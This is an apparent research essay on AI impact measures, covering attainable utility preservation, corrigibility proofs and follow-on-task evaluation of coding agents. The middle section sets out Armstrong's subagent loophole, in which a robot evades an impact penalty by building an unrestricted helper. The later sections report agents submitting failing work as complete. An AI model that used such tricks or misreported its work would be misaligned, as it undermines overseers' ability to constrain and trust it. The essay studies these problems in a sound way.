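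Nobody chose what the number should represent. A second network learned the Q-values for it over the next million steps. The agent then trained on the task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for actions that changed those Q-values compared with doing nothing.

One comparison agent trained without a penalty for the full 5 million steps, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm that the AUP agent also used. Another had a plain state-change penalty, which subtracts roughly the number of cells that differ from the start of the level. The experiments covered four tasks, usually with four sets of eight levels per task, and results were averaged over several random seeds. In the table, the AUP agent's figures are relative to the PPO agent without a penalty.

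| Task | What earns reward | AUP: side effects | AUP: reward | State-change penalty compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Growing grey cells on blue squares | 27.8% | Slightly higher | Similar side effects, less reward |
| prune-still-easy | Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| append-still | As append-still-easy, with more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
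| append-spawn | As append-still-easy, with objects that add yellow cells at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

The AUP agent caused fewer side effects than the PPO agent in all four tasks and matched or beat its reward in three. In append-spawn, the most chaotic task, it also finished its episodes in two thirds of the time PPO took. *SafeLife 1.0* speculated that an agent must give up some reward to avoid side effects, which may be true of perfect play, but these agents are far from perfect.

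The state-change penalty did well on side effects in the three tasks where nothing moves by itself. The number of changed cells in those tasks is almost the same as the hidden score, so the comparison favours this penalty. But it penalises all changes alike, even moving a crate that the agent could easily move back, and the agent earned less reward as a result. In append-spawn, yellow cells keep appearing whatever the agent does, so the penalty keeps growing, and the agent wandered erratically.

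### How random was the goal?

A variational autoencoder learns whatever helps it reconstruct the screen, so its output reflects regular features of the levels. Turner said on AXRP that it "compressed meaningful regularities" into the reward. To see how much this mattered, Turner and colleagues also tried a random weighted sum over a shrunken version of the screen as the auxiliary reward, with no autoencoder. This is closer to a truly random goal.

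In append-spawn, this version cut side effects by 48 per cent and earned as much reward as the autoencoder version. In append-still it did slightly worse than the autoencoder version, and in prune-still-easy it did no better than an agent without a penalty. If abilities were strongly linked across all goals, the random sum should have worked about as well as the learned number. The results better fit a weaker claim, that a goal protects the green cells when it captures some structure of the world they belong to. This agrees with Turner's reply to Filan about choosing goals of the right type.

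### One goal or several

Turner and colleagues suspected that a single auxiliary goal was enough because the attainable utilities of different goals are heavily correlated. Destroying a pattern lowers the attainable utility of most goals, so any one of them is likely to be affected. If so, extra goals should do no harm. Extra goals had helped in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife two did no better than one, and four or eight did worse, which Turner and colleagues could not explain.

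The experiment's design may explain part of the puzzle. It varied the number of auxiliary reward functions but kept the autoencoder's output at a single number. As the paper describes the set-up, each auxiliary reward is just that number, so eight functions would be eight copies of the same goal, each with its own imperfectly learned Q-values. If so, the experiment shows how learning errors accumulate but can't show whether a wider range of goals would help.

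The penalty may also have worked partly for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis. In append-still-easy and append-spawn, the AUP agent reached the PPO agent's final reward about when the PPO agent did, even though it began learning the task 1.1 million steps later. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty might act as a shaping reward, an extra signal that speeds up learning. An agent that plays better may accidentally run into fewer green cells, whether or not its auxiliary goal is related to them.

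The size of the effect is uncertain too. In the main experiment on append-still-easy, the AUP agent caused 27.8 per cent as many side effects as the PPO agent. When Turner and colleagues varied the settings on the same task, the version with the original settings caused just over half as many as PPO. Their data suggest that the results depend on which levels the random generator produces.

The main experiments tested the agents on the same eight levels they had trained on. Side effects tended to rise with the number of training levels, though AUP always caused fewer than PPO. In the hardest setting, where every episode took place on a new level, one AUP version that compressed the screen into 16 numbers instead of one still caused far fewer side effects without losing reward. This is the best evidence that the method can carry over to unfamiliar levels, but it comes from the easiest growing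 task.

### No replication so far

No replication of the SafeLife experiments or the test with 1,000 held-out goals seems to have been published between 2024 and 2026. Recent papers, such as Nayebi's, have extended the penalty instead of testing the hypothesis behind it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the random goals with scores from other sources, such as weaker language models that review an agent's proposed actions.

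## Whose options does the score protect?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) and the future-task reward both measure what the agent could still do. Whose abilities we measure hardly matters for a broken vase, since nobody can put flowers in it, but it matters a great deal for a locked door, which the agent may be able to open when other people can't.

### The robot keeps the key

Suppose a robot has just used the only key to a storeroom. It can keep the key or hang it back on the hook by the door, where a colleague would find it. The table gives the attainable utility of one goal, opening the door again, with a discount factor of 0.9.

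| What the robot does | Value to the robot | Value to the colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the key | 0.9 (open the door) | 0 |
| Hangs it on the hook | 0.81 (take the key, open the door) | 0.81 |

A robot rewarded for its own score on future tasks does better by keeping the key. AUP leads to the same choice. If the robot does nothing for a step, it still has the key, and its Q-value for the door is 0.81. If it spends the step hanging up the key, the Q-value is 0.729. AUP therefore penalizes returning the key by 0.081 and doesn't penalize keeping it. With the future-task filter, the two choices score the same, because the robot gets no credit for being closer to an open door than it would have been by default. But returning the key takes a step, so the robot still keeps it.

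When Turner first proposed AUP, he considered measuring what people can attain, but he found this complicated and argued that the agent's own abilities worked better as a stand-in. An agent can learn its own Q-values from experience, but to estimate a person's, it has to know what that person wants and can do. One commenter added that an agent penalized for every change in what people can attain would never help anybody, since helping people also changes what they can attain.

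### Rewarding the agent for what others can do next

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, a paper from the University of Toronto, put other agents into the reward. In their main setting, one agent learns to do a task. When it has finished, others act in the same place, following fixed policies that the first agent can't change. The first agent's reward is

before the last step: α₁ × r

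on the last step: α₁ × r + γ × α₂ × the sum, over every V, of P(V) × V(final state)

r is the agent's task reward. Each V is a value function, which gives the total reward someone can expect to collect from a given state, and P(V) is the probability that V is the correct value function. The weights α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". If α₂ is 0, the agent considers only itself.

If the sum uses the agent's own optimal values and there is no discounting, the formula becomes the future-task reward in its simplest form, without the filter. So without discounting or the filter, the two methods differ only in whose values they use.

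The published version of *Be Considerate* (2022) compares them in a small kitchen, where an agent loses a point for every step. Each table cell gives the first agent's extra steps, then the next agent's.

| Scene | No extra reward | First agent's own future tasks | Next agent's prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, impossible | 1, impossible | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
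| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, the first agent has to close the fridge so that the remaining food doesn't spoil. Both methods achieve this, because the two agents have the same abilities. In Peanut, the next agent has an allergy. An agent that plans for its own return wipes the kitchen, which takes one step, but the next agent can't cook unless somebody disinfects it, which takes two steps. In Salt, the first agent is tall and puts the salt on the top shelf, where the next agent, who is shorter, takes longer to reach it. In Cookies, the first agent turns on an oven it doesn't need, which saves the next agent two steps.

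The 2021 version also includes a problem much like the storeroom, in which two agents each have to make a box in a factory with only one key. When the agents worked at the same time, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues gave the first agent a share α₂ of the other's reward at every step.

| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
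| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so even a very small coefficient is enough to make it return the key. A larger coefficient can lead to wasted effort. When the agents worked one after the other, a first agent with a high α₂ lost 12 points by carrying extra wood to the factory for the second, and their average reward fell.

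A variant of the formula requires knowing only which tasks others might want to start, not their values. On the last step, the agent gets α₂ times the probability that the next task can still begin. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested it with a mail-room key that five other agents might need. With α₂ at 1, the agent left the key in the nearest room, which only two of the five could enter. With α₂ at 5, it carried the key further, to a room open to four of them, and with α₂ at 25, further still, to the common area. When α₂ is 5, raising the probability from 40 to 80 per cent is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 points, so the agent will take up to about two extra steps to do so.

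When the score covers several people, their interests can conflict. In another test, an agent could take a short cut through a neighbour's garden. With a coefficient of 1 for the neighbour, the agent went round the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take the longer route too. In a test where six agents wanted to play with the same doll, the best place to leave it depended on the formula. Maximising the average put the doll near the majority, and maximising the worst case put it where the longest walk was as short as possible. A third version, which counts only losses compared with the starting state, left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made things worse for one agent.

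These scenes show that the formula works as intended when the agent knows the others' prospects, and in most of them it knew the next agent's value function exactly. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't address how to obtain realistic value functions, and they warn that wrong ones could lead to harm. If one person's rewards are on a much larger scale than another's, they can also dominate the sum. And if the others' prospects are bad, the agent may put off finishing so that it never receives the final score. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if there is no discounting, every step gives the agent a negative reward and the agent can finish. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to planning instead of learning, and defines side effects by how they affect other agents' ability to act.

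### One agent, several stakeholders

In a 2021 workshop talk, Turner extended AUP to an agent that works for more than one person. In his example, an agent makes one tea and one coffee per turn, and it can permanently switch to making two teas or two coffees. One of its owners values only tea and the other only coffee, and they have agreed on how much weight to give each owner's wishes.

Suppose the coffee drinker's weight is 0.6 and the tea drinker's is 0.4. One coffee and one tea are worth 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 per turn, while two coffees are worth 1.2, so the agent switches to coffee and can never make tea again. This may be fair if the owners never interact again. But the tea drinker might later get a diamond that the coffee drinker wants badly, and offer it in exchange for control of the agent. If the agent can only make coffee by then, the tea drinker has no reason to make the offer, and both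 owners miss a trade that would have benefited them.

Turner's proposal adds the attainable utility of each owner's goal to the reward:

reward = weighted reward + p/(1 − p) × weighted attainable utility

where p is the chance per turn that the owners will renegotiate. With a discount factor of 0.9, the mixed state has an attainable utility of 19 for either owner, since the agent can switch on the next turn. The coffee state has 20 for one and 0 for the other, a weighted value of 12. If p is 0.1, staying mixed is worth 1 + 19/9 = 3.1 per turn and coffee is worth 1.2 + 12/9 = 2.5, so the agent waits. It specialises only if p is below about 0.028, which means that the owners expect to renegotiate after 36 turns or more.

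Turner called this proposal a first attempt, made after less than 20 hours' thought, and presented no experiments. The proposed score protects the agent's ability to serve each owner, which is closer to what people want than its ability to pursue random goals. But it doesn't protect what the owners can do for themselves. Turner acknowledged that an agent able to serve everyone is of no use if people can no longer redirect it. He also acknowledged that one agent's ability to make tea doesn't mean it will let another agent make tea.

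### The helper

Measuring the agent's own abilities also leaves a loophole. In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined a robot that is rewarded for pressing a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Any robot that enters one of the alcoves along the corridor permanently gains the power to teleport. To prevent this, the designer uses AUP with one auxiliary goal, pressing a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach. With a discount factor of 0.9, this goal is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 to a robot two moves from an alcove and 0.81 to a robot one move away. If the penalty is heavy enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest alcove.

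But the robot can also build a second robot from parts lying nearby. The first robot stays two moves from an alcove throughout, so the length of its own route to the red button never changes and it gets no penalty. When the helper is ready, the first robot does nothing from then on, which the stepwise baseline never penalises. The helper enters the alcove, gains the power to teleport and presses the blue button. The first robot does better this way whenever building the helper is at least three turns quicker than walking.

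The trick works because the penalty depends on what the first robot could achieve if it went for the red button itself. The helper's powers affect the penalty only if the helper would use them for the first robot, and the first robot can program it not to.

Armstrong worked through the other designs in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). If the penalty uses rollouts in which the robot follows some default policy, the robot can program the helper to behave well as long as the robot follows that policy, and to act without restriction otherwise. The robot then departs from the policy at once. This trick fails if the default is to do nothing, because the robot really is doing nothing, so the rollouts include whatever the helper will do.

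With the whole-episode baseline, the result depends on whether the penalty counts losses or gains. A penalty on losses still works, because a robot that gives its only set of legs to an independent helper can no longer reach the red button. A penalty on gains mostly fails, because a helper that takes no orders adds nothing to what the robot itself can do. Armstrong concluded that a helper would mostly defeat AUP but not relative reachability. He also argued more generally that an agent can lower such a penalty by limiting its own future actions. For example, a robot that makes itself unable to turn lowers the penalty for walking straight past the red button, because it can no longer step onto it.

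### How far the replies succeed

Turner called the problem the main open challenge in measuring impact. He proposed dropping the auxiliary goals and instead penalizing the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own task. He argued that the agent would have no reason to build a helper that keeps this ability from rising, because the helper would also keep the agent from doing its task any better.

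Armstrong also described a way around this, though Turner credits Ofer with pointing it out first. Suppose the helper will take ten turns to build. The robot programs it to hold the robot back for one turn before pursuing the task if the helper is ready on time, and to start the task immediately if it is ready one turn late. At every step, continuing to build and pausing for a turn then lead to the same result, so no step gets a penalty, although the finished helper may be very powerful. Turner mostly agreed and wondered whether some other design would remove the incentive.

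Another reply was that an agent which builds a helper and then stops has in effect moved to the whole-episode baseline, so rollouts will include any damage the helper does. This is true if the rollouts assume inaction, as Armstrong's own analysis allows, and the model can predict the helper. A third commenter thought the root of the problem was that the penalty doesn't distinguish helpers from people. If Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, responsibility depends on Carl's age and much else, and the commenter doubted that a simple formula could settle such cases. Turner replied that responsibility was "a red herring" and that simple measures had already scaled to complex environments.

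The replies therefore work for penalties on losses but not for penalties on gains, which AUP includes to discourage agents from acquiring power. Turner's point about scaling doesn't help much, because neither the gridworlds nor SafeLife let the agent build another agent. However, Armstrong's examples use a single auxiliary goal. He acknowledged that a large set of goals would put many constraints on the helper, and his argument that an agent could satisfy them all depends on the agent being cleverer than he is.

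### High ability and unchanged ability

Suppose an agent can take over a building's locks, which would raise its average attainable utility from 0.5 to 0.9. Before weighting, a measure that rewards high ability adds 0.4 to the agent's score, AUP subtracts at least 0.4, and a measure that counts only losses adds and subtracts nothing. The score in the theorem about an agent that learns its goal late also rewards gains. Turner and colleagues mention the risk that a real agent would resist correction, and also that it might wander so far away that nobody can easily reach it.

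One alternative is to reward the agent for the human's empowerment, a measure from information theory of how much control somebody has over what happens next. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can bring about in a given number of steps. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report that Yuqing Du and others (2020) rewarded an assistant for an estimate of the human's empowerment, and that in some cases this worked better than trying to infer the human's goal. They object that the measure may also count features of the world that people have no interest in controlling.

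Empowerment also doesn't depend on which particular options a person has. Someone who can get into any of four rooms has an empowerment of 2 bits. If the assistant locks the study and unlocks the cellar, she can still get into four rooms, so her empowerment is unchanged, though she may have needed the study. The average attainable utility over all goals has the same weakness if every room is equally likely to be the goal. AUP's penalty adds up the size of the change for each goal, so it would count the lost study and the gained cellar separately if it were computed for her abilities instead of the assistant's. A value function like the one in *Be Considerate* would fall if she was likely to want the study.

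### A proof that puts human control first

In a 2025 paper on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction, Nayebi names a few human options to protect. He follows a 2015 definition by Nate Soares and others, in which a corrigible agent shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from using the off-switch, doesn't press it itself, passes these traits on to any agent it creates, and otherwise does its task.

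In the simplest case, the agent and a human play one round, and each may see only part of the situation. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a yes or no. Nayebi proves that an agent which perfectly maximises his five ranked terms will wait, leave the off switch working, say only true things, and pursue the task only within those limits. The first term is 1 for waiting and −1 otherwise, so waiting instead of acting without approval always raises that term by 2 points. Nayebi weights it so heavily that this gain exceeds any possible loss in the lower terms.

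The AUP-like term, fourth in the ranking, contributes little to this result. Once the agent always waits, that term only affects which true message it sends. The proof holds for any choice of auxiliary functions and assumes that some true message has no impact, so it is not evidence that random goals protect what people can do.

The result also extends to several rounds and to agents whose five terms are learned and slightly wrong. The chance that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or causes an impact is then at most a constant times the size of the errors. Adjusting the weights is enough to meet the conditions only if the discount factor is below 1/3, or lower still when the smallest possible impact penalty is small. At 1/3, a reward two steps away counts for a ninth of an immediate one. For more patient agents, Nayebi caps the size of the rewards. The bound also grows quickly with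 the number of rounds. With a discount factor of 0.3 and ten rounds, one of its multipliers is about 73,000, so the bound is useful only if the errors are tiny.

Nayebi requires every agent the first one creates to have the same five terms and to meet the same conditions itself. This rules out Armstrong's helper, which shared the first robot's goals, including a penalty that still referred to the first robot's abilities. Somebody must still decide what counts as a created agent. Armstrong pointed out that a robot could set a boulder rolling, and a boulder has no goals to inherit. Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether an agent rewritten by an attacker will ever misbehave, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

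Keeping the human's right to refuse also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In one of Nayebi's examples, the human approves whatever the agent proposes, so a perfectly corrigible agent carries out a harmful action. To show that people benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the overseer refuses whenever the action is likely to be worse than shutting down.

The paper contains no experiments. For language models, Nayebi suggests measuring impact as a distance between a model's internal representations. He says this works for chats of about 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but that measuring the impact of agents that use tools for hours will require richer data.

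## How can follow-on tasks measure what a language-model agent leaves behind?

Nayebi's proof leaves open how to measure the impact of an agent that uses tools for hours. Nobody can calculate attainable utility for a software repository or a folder of documents, but once the agent finishes, an evaluator can save a copy of what it leaves, start a new agent there, and see whether that agent succeeds at other tasks.

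### From attainable utility to a success rate

The closest theoretical precedent is the delayed specification score of Turner and colleagues. It depends mostly on how much reward the best possible policy for a newly revealed goal could collect from the state an agent has reached. A solver could find that policy in their gridworlds, but SafeLife was far too large to solve this way, and they left bigger environments to future work.

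With follow-on tasks, a real request, such as fixing a bug, takes the place of the random reward function. Hidden tests decide whether the attempt succeeded, so the result is 1 or 0 instead of a sum of rewards. A follow-on agent, which may be a model or a person, takes the place of the best possible policy. The evaluator samples n tasks and runs each one twice, once from the state the first agent left and once from a **reference state**, which plays the part of the baseline. The estimate is

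follow-on score = (1 / n) × the sum, over the n tasks, of [success from the agent's state − success from the reference state].

If follow-on agents solve 52 per cent of the tasks from the agent's state and 60 per cent from the reference state, the score is −0.08, a loss of 8 percentage points.

If a follow-on agent solves a task, the task was certainly still achievable, but if it fails, the task may have become impossible or the agent may have missed a solution. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) separated these two explanations for failure in *SecondChance*. They saved 129 states in which a language-model agent had just made a mistake while using tools, such as changing the wrong record. Before testing any model, they looked for repairs themselves. For 57 of the mistakes, they found a sequence of permitted actions and confirmed that it worked on a restored copy. For 15, they proved from the environment's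 code that no available operation could repair the mistake, and the other 57 remained unknown. When they had language models resume from the saved states, no model ever repaired 12 of the 57 mistakes known to be repairable, even with written guidance on how to do it. An evaluator who counted every failure as a lost option would have wrongly classified those 12 mistakes as permanent.

Agents can achieve much less than is possible. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected end states from agents that had submitted a task as complete although hidden tests still failed. They then gave other agents the original request, starting them from either that unfinished work or a clean copy. On programming tasks, the success rates of the five agents tested were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower when they started from the unfinished work. Each agent could have discarded the inherited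 changes and started again from the original version, but none ever did.

An ideal planner would have lost almost nothing, because it could have got back to the clean copy with a command or two. Attainable utility preservation assumes the best possible policy, so it would hardly penalise the agents that left this code behind. The follow-on score penalises them heavily because real successors don't plan ideally. For a team that has to keep working in the repository, what its agents will actually manage matters more than what an ideal planner could do.

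### Saving the state and starting afresh

The evaluator has to reproduce the end state exactly, because each follow-on run needs its own copy. For code, Li and colleagues saved all of the agent's edits as a patch and reapplied it to the original version. In some other tasks, the agent worked on a whole machine, where it could leave behind installed software and running programs as well as files. For these, they recorded every terminal interaction, replayed the sequence on a fresh machine and saved the result, including running programs. They also reran the hidden tests on each reconstructed state to confirm that it still failed them.

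Every follow-on task needs a fresh session, in which the agent receives the files and the new request but none of the earlier conversation. Otherwise the score would also reflect what the agent remembers. An agent that recalls why it put a function in an odd place may cope well with code that would confuse anyone else. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this rule even when the same system did both tasks, so only the repository carried over. Li and colleagues also withheld the history of commits (saved versions) that produced the inherited code.

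Results on follow-on tasks also depend on how much help the agent gets with the state it inherits. Dokme and colleagues, who were studying how agents recover from mistakes, passed on the full record of earlier actions and varied what else the model was told. In one group of tasks, telling the model that something had gone wrong, or where, made almost no difference. With guidance on how to repair the error, the number of runs that corrected it rose from 10 to 70 out of 228. The state and the models were the same throughout, so a comparison between two end states is fair only if the follow-on agents receive the same information about both.

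The hidden tests must also stay hidden from later agents. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) describes chains of tasks in which each turn starts from the files the agent left in the previous ones. The researchers copy the tests in only after the agent stops, and remove them before the next turn. They also delete the project's own test files at the start, because they often reveal conventions that the agent is supposed to discover. Deleting these files makes the experiment cleaner but less realistic, since a developer who takes over a project normally has its tests.

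An evaluator must also decide which end states to include. Li and colleagues kept only work that an agent had submitted as finished and that failed the hidden tests, so their result measures the harm from inheriting failed work, not the average harm from inheriting an agent's work. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, kept only code that completed its first task correctly, to isolate how easy it is to build on. Pan and colleagues kept everything, including runs in which the agent produced no usable change. Their approach comes closest to what a user would experience, but it mixes broken code with working code that is awkward to extend.

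### What to compare the state with

The obvious reference is the files as they were before the first agent began. If nobody else is working in the repository, they would be in the same state if the agent had done nothing. This reference suits follow-on tasks unrelated to the first task. It also suits the design of Li and colleagues, where the follow-on task repeats the original request and a negative score means the next agent would have been better off if the first had not tried.

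Comparing follow-on results from the first agent's final state with those from the untouched start works badly when the follow-on task depends on the first one. Suppose the first task is to add an export function to a program, and the follow-on task is to let users choose the format of the exported file. The untouched program has no export function, so an agent starting there has to write one before extending it. It will fail more often, and the first agent's state will look good by comparison even if its code is poor.

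Such dependence is common in real projects. Pan and colleagues took 200 later tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects and found that 145 of them extended, modified or relied on behaviour that an earlier task in the same sequence had introduced. This dependence can distort the score. Suppose a follow-on agent solves 50 per cent of the 200 tasks after a competent first change and 45 per cent after the tested agent's change. From the untouched start, it solves 50 per cent of the 55 independent tasks but only 20 per cent of the 145 dependent ones, or about 28 per cent overall. The tested agent's change then scores +17 points against the untouched start, because the benefit of completing the first task outweighs the side effect, but −5 against the competent change.

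Using a competent person's completion as the reference removes this problem, because both states then contain the wanted result. Pan and colleagues used patches by the project's own developers, which are already in its history. Patel and colleagues also used human code. Doing nothing isn't an option in their design, because they delete the bodies of the functions that matter, leaving a skeleton that doesn't work, and the first task is to fill them in again.

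A score of zero then means that the agent's work is as good a starting point as the person's. The agent's work may still have side effects, because developers also make changes that cause trouble later. The comparison may also favour the developers for reasons unrelated to damage. Models may have seen the developers' code in training, and tests from the project's history may rely on the names the developers chose, so an equally good function with another name would fail.

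A third possible reference is the end state from a second run of the same agent on the same first task. This comparison shows how much runs differ and whether a particular run was unusually bad. It can't show how much damage the agent usually does, because the two end states should be equally good on average. A company about to replace one version of an agent with another could use the old version's end states as the reference, to learn whether the new version does more damage.

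| Reference state | What a score of zero means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched start | The first task made later tasks neither easier nor harder | Counts the wanted result as a benefit and can hide damage |
| A competent person's completion | The agent's work is as good to build on as the person's | Includes the person's own side effects |
| A second run of the same agent | The two runs left equally good states | Can't show the agent's usual damage |

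Whichever reference the evaluator picks, some of the gap will be due to chance, because a language model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, agents in both conditions began the first task of each sequence from identical code, so any difference on that task had to be noise. The difference was 1.8 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 3.7, so a gap of a point or two on later tasks would have meant little.

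### Who attempts the follow-on task

The follow-on score depends on which agent takes over the work, whereas the theory assumes one best policy. Li and colleagues gave the same inherited programming work to five models. The last column is the success rate from inherited code divided by the success rate from a clean start.

| Follow-on agent | Clean start | Inherited code | Loss in points | Share of success kept |
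|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 52.2 | 28% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 53.5 | 22% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 32.0 | 51% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 44.8 | 22% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 20.6 | 60% |

The states were the same in every row, so the code alone can't explain why one model lost 53.5 points and another 20.6. General skill doesn't explain it either, since the model with the lowest success rate from a clean start lost the least. Li and colleagues attribute much of the loss to "acceptance bias", in which an agent relies on the inherited work to decide what remains to be done and doesn't check that work against the request. In 59 to 88 per cent of failed attempts, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start.

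In one case, the inherited code for an encryption package failed 11 tests that Gemini-3.8-Flash passed when it started from clean code. Starting from the inherited code, the model reviewed the changes, ran the package's own tests, which passed, and submitted without editing any files. GPT-6-Sol named the defect and tried to fix it in 11 of the 30 failed attempts the researchers examined, while three of the other models did so in at most 2 of 30.

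Part of each loss is therefore due to the successor and not the state. But all five models did worse from the inherited code, whichever of the three models had produced it, which is good evidence that the states themselves were a handicap. An evaluator can separate the two influences by running several follow-on agents on the end states of several first agents. A loss that all the follow-on agents share comes from the state, while a loss that only one of them suffers depends as much on that agent as on the state.

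The choice of follow-on agent depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If a team will use one product for all its maintenance, running the same model on both tasks is the most realistic test. But this test is a poor way to rank products, because a product can lose points either for leaving bad code or for being bad at handling it. To rank products, the evaluator should use the same follow-on agent after each one.

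A fixed agent that is much stronger than the others may repair the damage on the way and succeed anyway, so it helps to record its effort too. Pan and colleagues counted tokens and requests to the model, but only for tasks that the agent solved from both states, because failed runs stop at different points and an agent that gives up early would look efficient. An agent too weak to solve any task from either state scores zero, however bad the state left behind is.

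If the aim is to protect what people can do, people would be the most informative follow-on agents. Patel and colleagues considered using them but decided against it, because they would have had to recruit many developers and it's hard to control for how well each one knows a given project. The usual follow-on score therefore protects the options of other language models, much as attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. Code that confuses a model may be clear to a person, and vice versa.

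### Where the tasks come from

The future-task reward requires a probability for each later task, and Krakovna and colleagues made all the tasks equally likely. With real tasks, the evaluator sets those probabilities by choosing where the tasks come from.

Follow-on tasks drawn from a project's history come closest to real demand, because somebody once wanted each change. But old changes are hard to turn into tasks that still run. In *Change2Task*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed a merged change from an up-to-date version of the project and made restoring its function the follow-on task. They kept a task only if its tests passed on the current code, failed once the change was removed and passed again after it was restored. From 1,130 merged changes they got 900 usable tasks. Agents solved 41.1 per cent of these tasks and the same share of the original versions. The two versions of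 a task had the same outcome 89.7 per cent of the time, and some of the disagreement is probably the usual variation between runs.

Qi and colleagues also built 1,000 tasks from 11 private industrial repositories, where models are less likely to have seen the answers. Even with three attempts per task, the strongest model solved only 14.6 per cent of them. Such tasks are currently a poor choice for measuring side effects, because if a follow-on agent fails from both states, the pair contributes nothing to the score. An evaluator needs tasks that the agent sometimes solves.

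A language model can write any number of tasks, even for projects without a useful history to draw them from. Patel and colleagues used a model to write the description of the first task, and kept the original benchmark issue, with its tests, as the follow-on task. If a model also writes the follow-on tasks, they reflect its predictions of what people might ask instead of the real distribution of requests. The tasks may also suit the way models write code. Someone then has to check that the tests require only what the instructions state.

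In an inverse task, the follow-on agent tries to undo the first agent's work, and the evaluator compares the result with the original. This round trip needs no hidden tests, which makes it useful for documents. It is a practical version of the reversibility score from the start of the theory. The comparison shows whether anything was lost, but not whether the edited document is a good basis for new work. The follow-on agent must not have access to the original, or it could copy it.

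Finally, the evaluator can use the tests of earlier tasks as the follow-on tasks and rerun them on the end state. This method needs by far the fewest resources because it requires no follow-on agent, whose skill and luck would otherwise affect the score. The pass-to-pass tests in SWE-bench work this way. Such tests detect only damage to behaviour that somebody has already tested.

### How many tasks are enough?

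Suppose an evaluator runs 200 follow-on tasks, each from both states, with these results.

| | Solved from the agent's state | Failed from the agent's state |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved from the reference state** | 90 | 30 |
| **Failed from the reference state** | 14 | 66 |

The success rate is 60 per cent from the reference state and 52 per cent from the agent's state, a loss of 8 points. Only the 44 tasks whose results differ between the two states provide evidence about which state is better, because the other 156 have the same result from both.

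If the two states were equally good, each of these 44 tasks would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 14 or fewer heads in 44 tosses is about 0.011. Doubling it, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.02. This is the exact McNemar test, which Pan and colleagues also used. In their data, 412 of 1,996 pairs (21 per cent) differed on the strictest measure of success, so the 22 per cent in this example is realistic.

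Running the same tasks from both states avoids the noise that differences in difficulty between two task sets would add. If the evaluator had used 200 tasks for one state and a different 200 for the other, the same success rates would have given a p-value of about 0.11.

Even so, 200 pairs is a small sample. With 100 pairs in the same proportions, 15 tasks change from success to failure and 7 from failure to success. The loss is still 8 points, but the p-value is about 0.13, so the evaluator can no longer rule out chance. With all 200 pairs, the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of about 2 points to one of about 14. An evaluator who expects a true loss of 8 points needs around 270 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

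These figures assume that the pairs are independent, which is often false. If 10 follow-on tasks start from each of 20 end states, one bad state can spoil all 10 of its tasks. Suppose the results from a single state have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large, and 200 pairs are equivalent to about 105 independent ones, which brings the p-value back to roughly 0.13. If all 200 tasks start from one end state, the test can show that this state is bad but not that the agent usually leaves bad states. Pan and colleagues allowed for this dependence by resampling whole repositories when they calculated their intervals.

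Rare faults are much harder to catch. If an agent has broken something that matters to only 2 per cent of later tasks, the chance that n randomly drawn tasks all miss it is 0.98ⁿ. An evaluator therefore needs at least 149 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one that the fault affects.

Follow-on tasks can touch the fault without the evaluator detecting it. In 200 tasks, the fault would cause about four extra failures. If the follow-on agent's own inconsistency produces 14 differences in each direction, the evaluator sees 18 differences in one direction and 14 in the other, which gives a p-value of about 0.6. Detecting a loss of 2 percentage points against that much noise, with the same 80 per cent chance as before, would take about 3,100 pairs.

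The evaluator can more easily rerun each of the 18 tasks several times from both states. If the follow-on agent normally solves a task half the time, it will fail five times in a row only about 3 per cent of the time, whereas a real fault may make it fail every time. The evaluator may then find in the logs that several of the failures have the same cause.

Another option is to choose tasks that involve the files the first agent changed. If the fault affects 20 per cent of those tasks, 14 draws give the same 95 per cent chance of hitting it at least once. But the average over such tasks overstates the damage to a typical later task, so the evaluator has to weight each task by how often people would ask for it.

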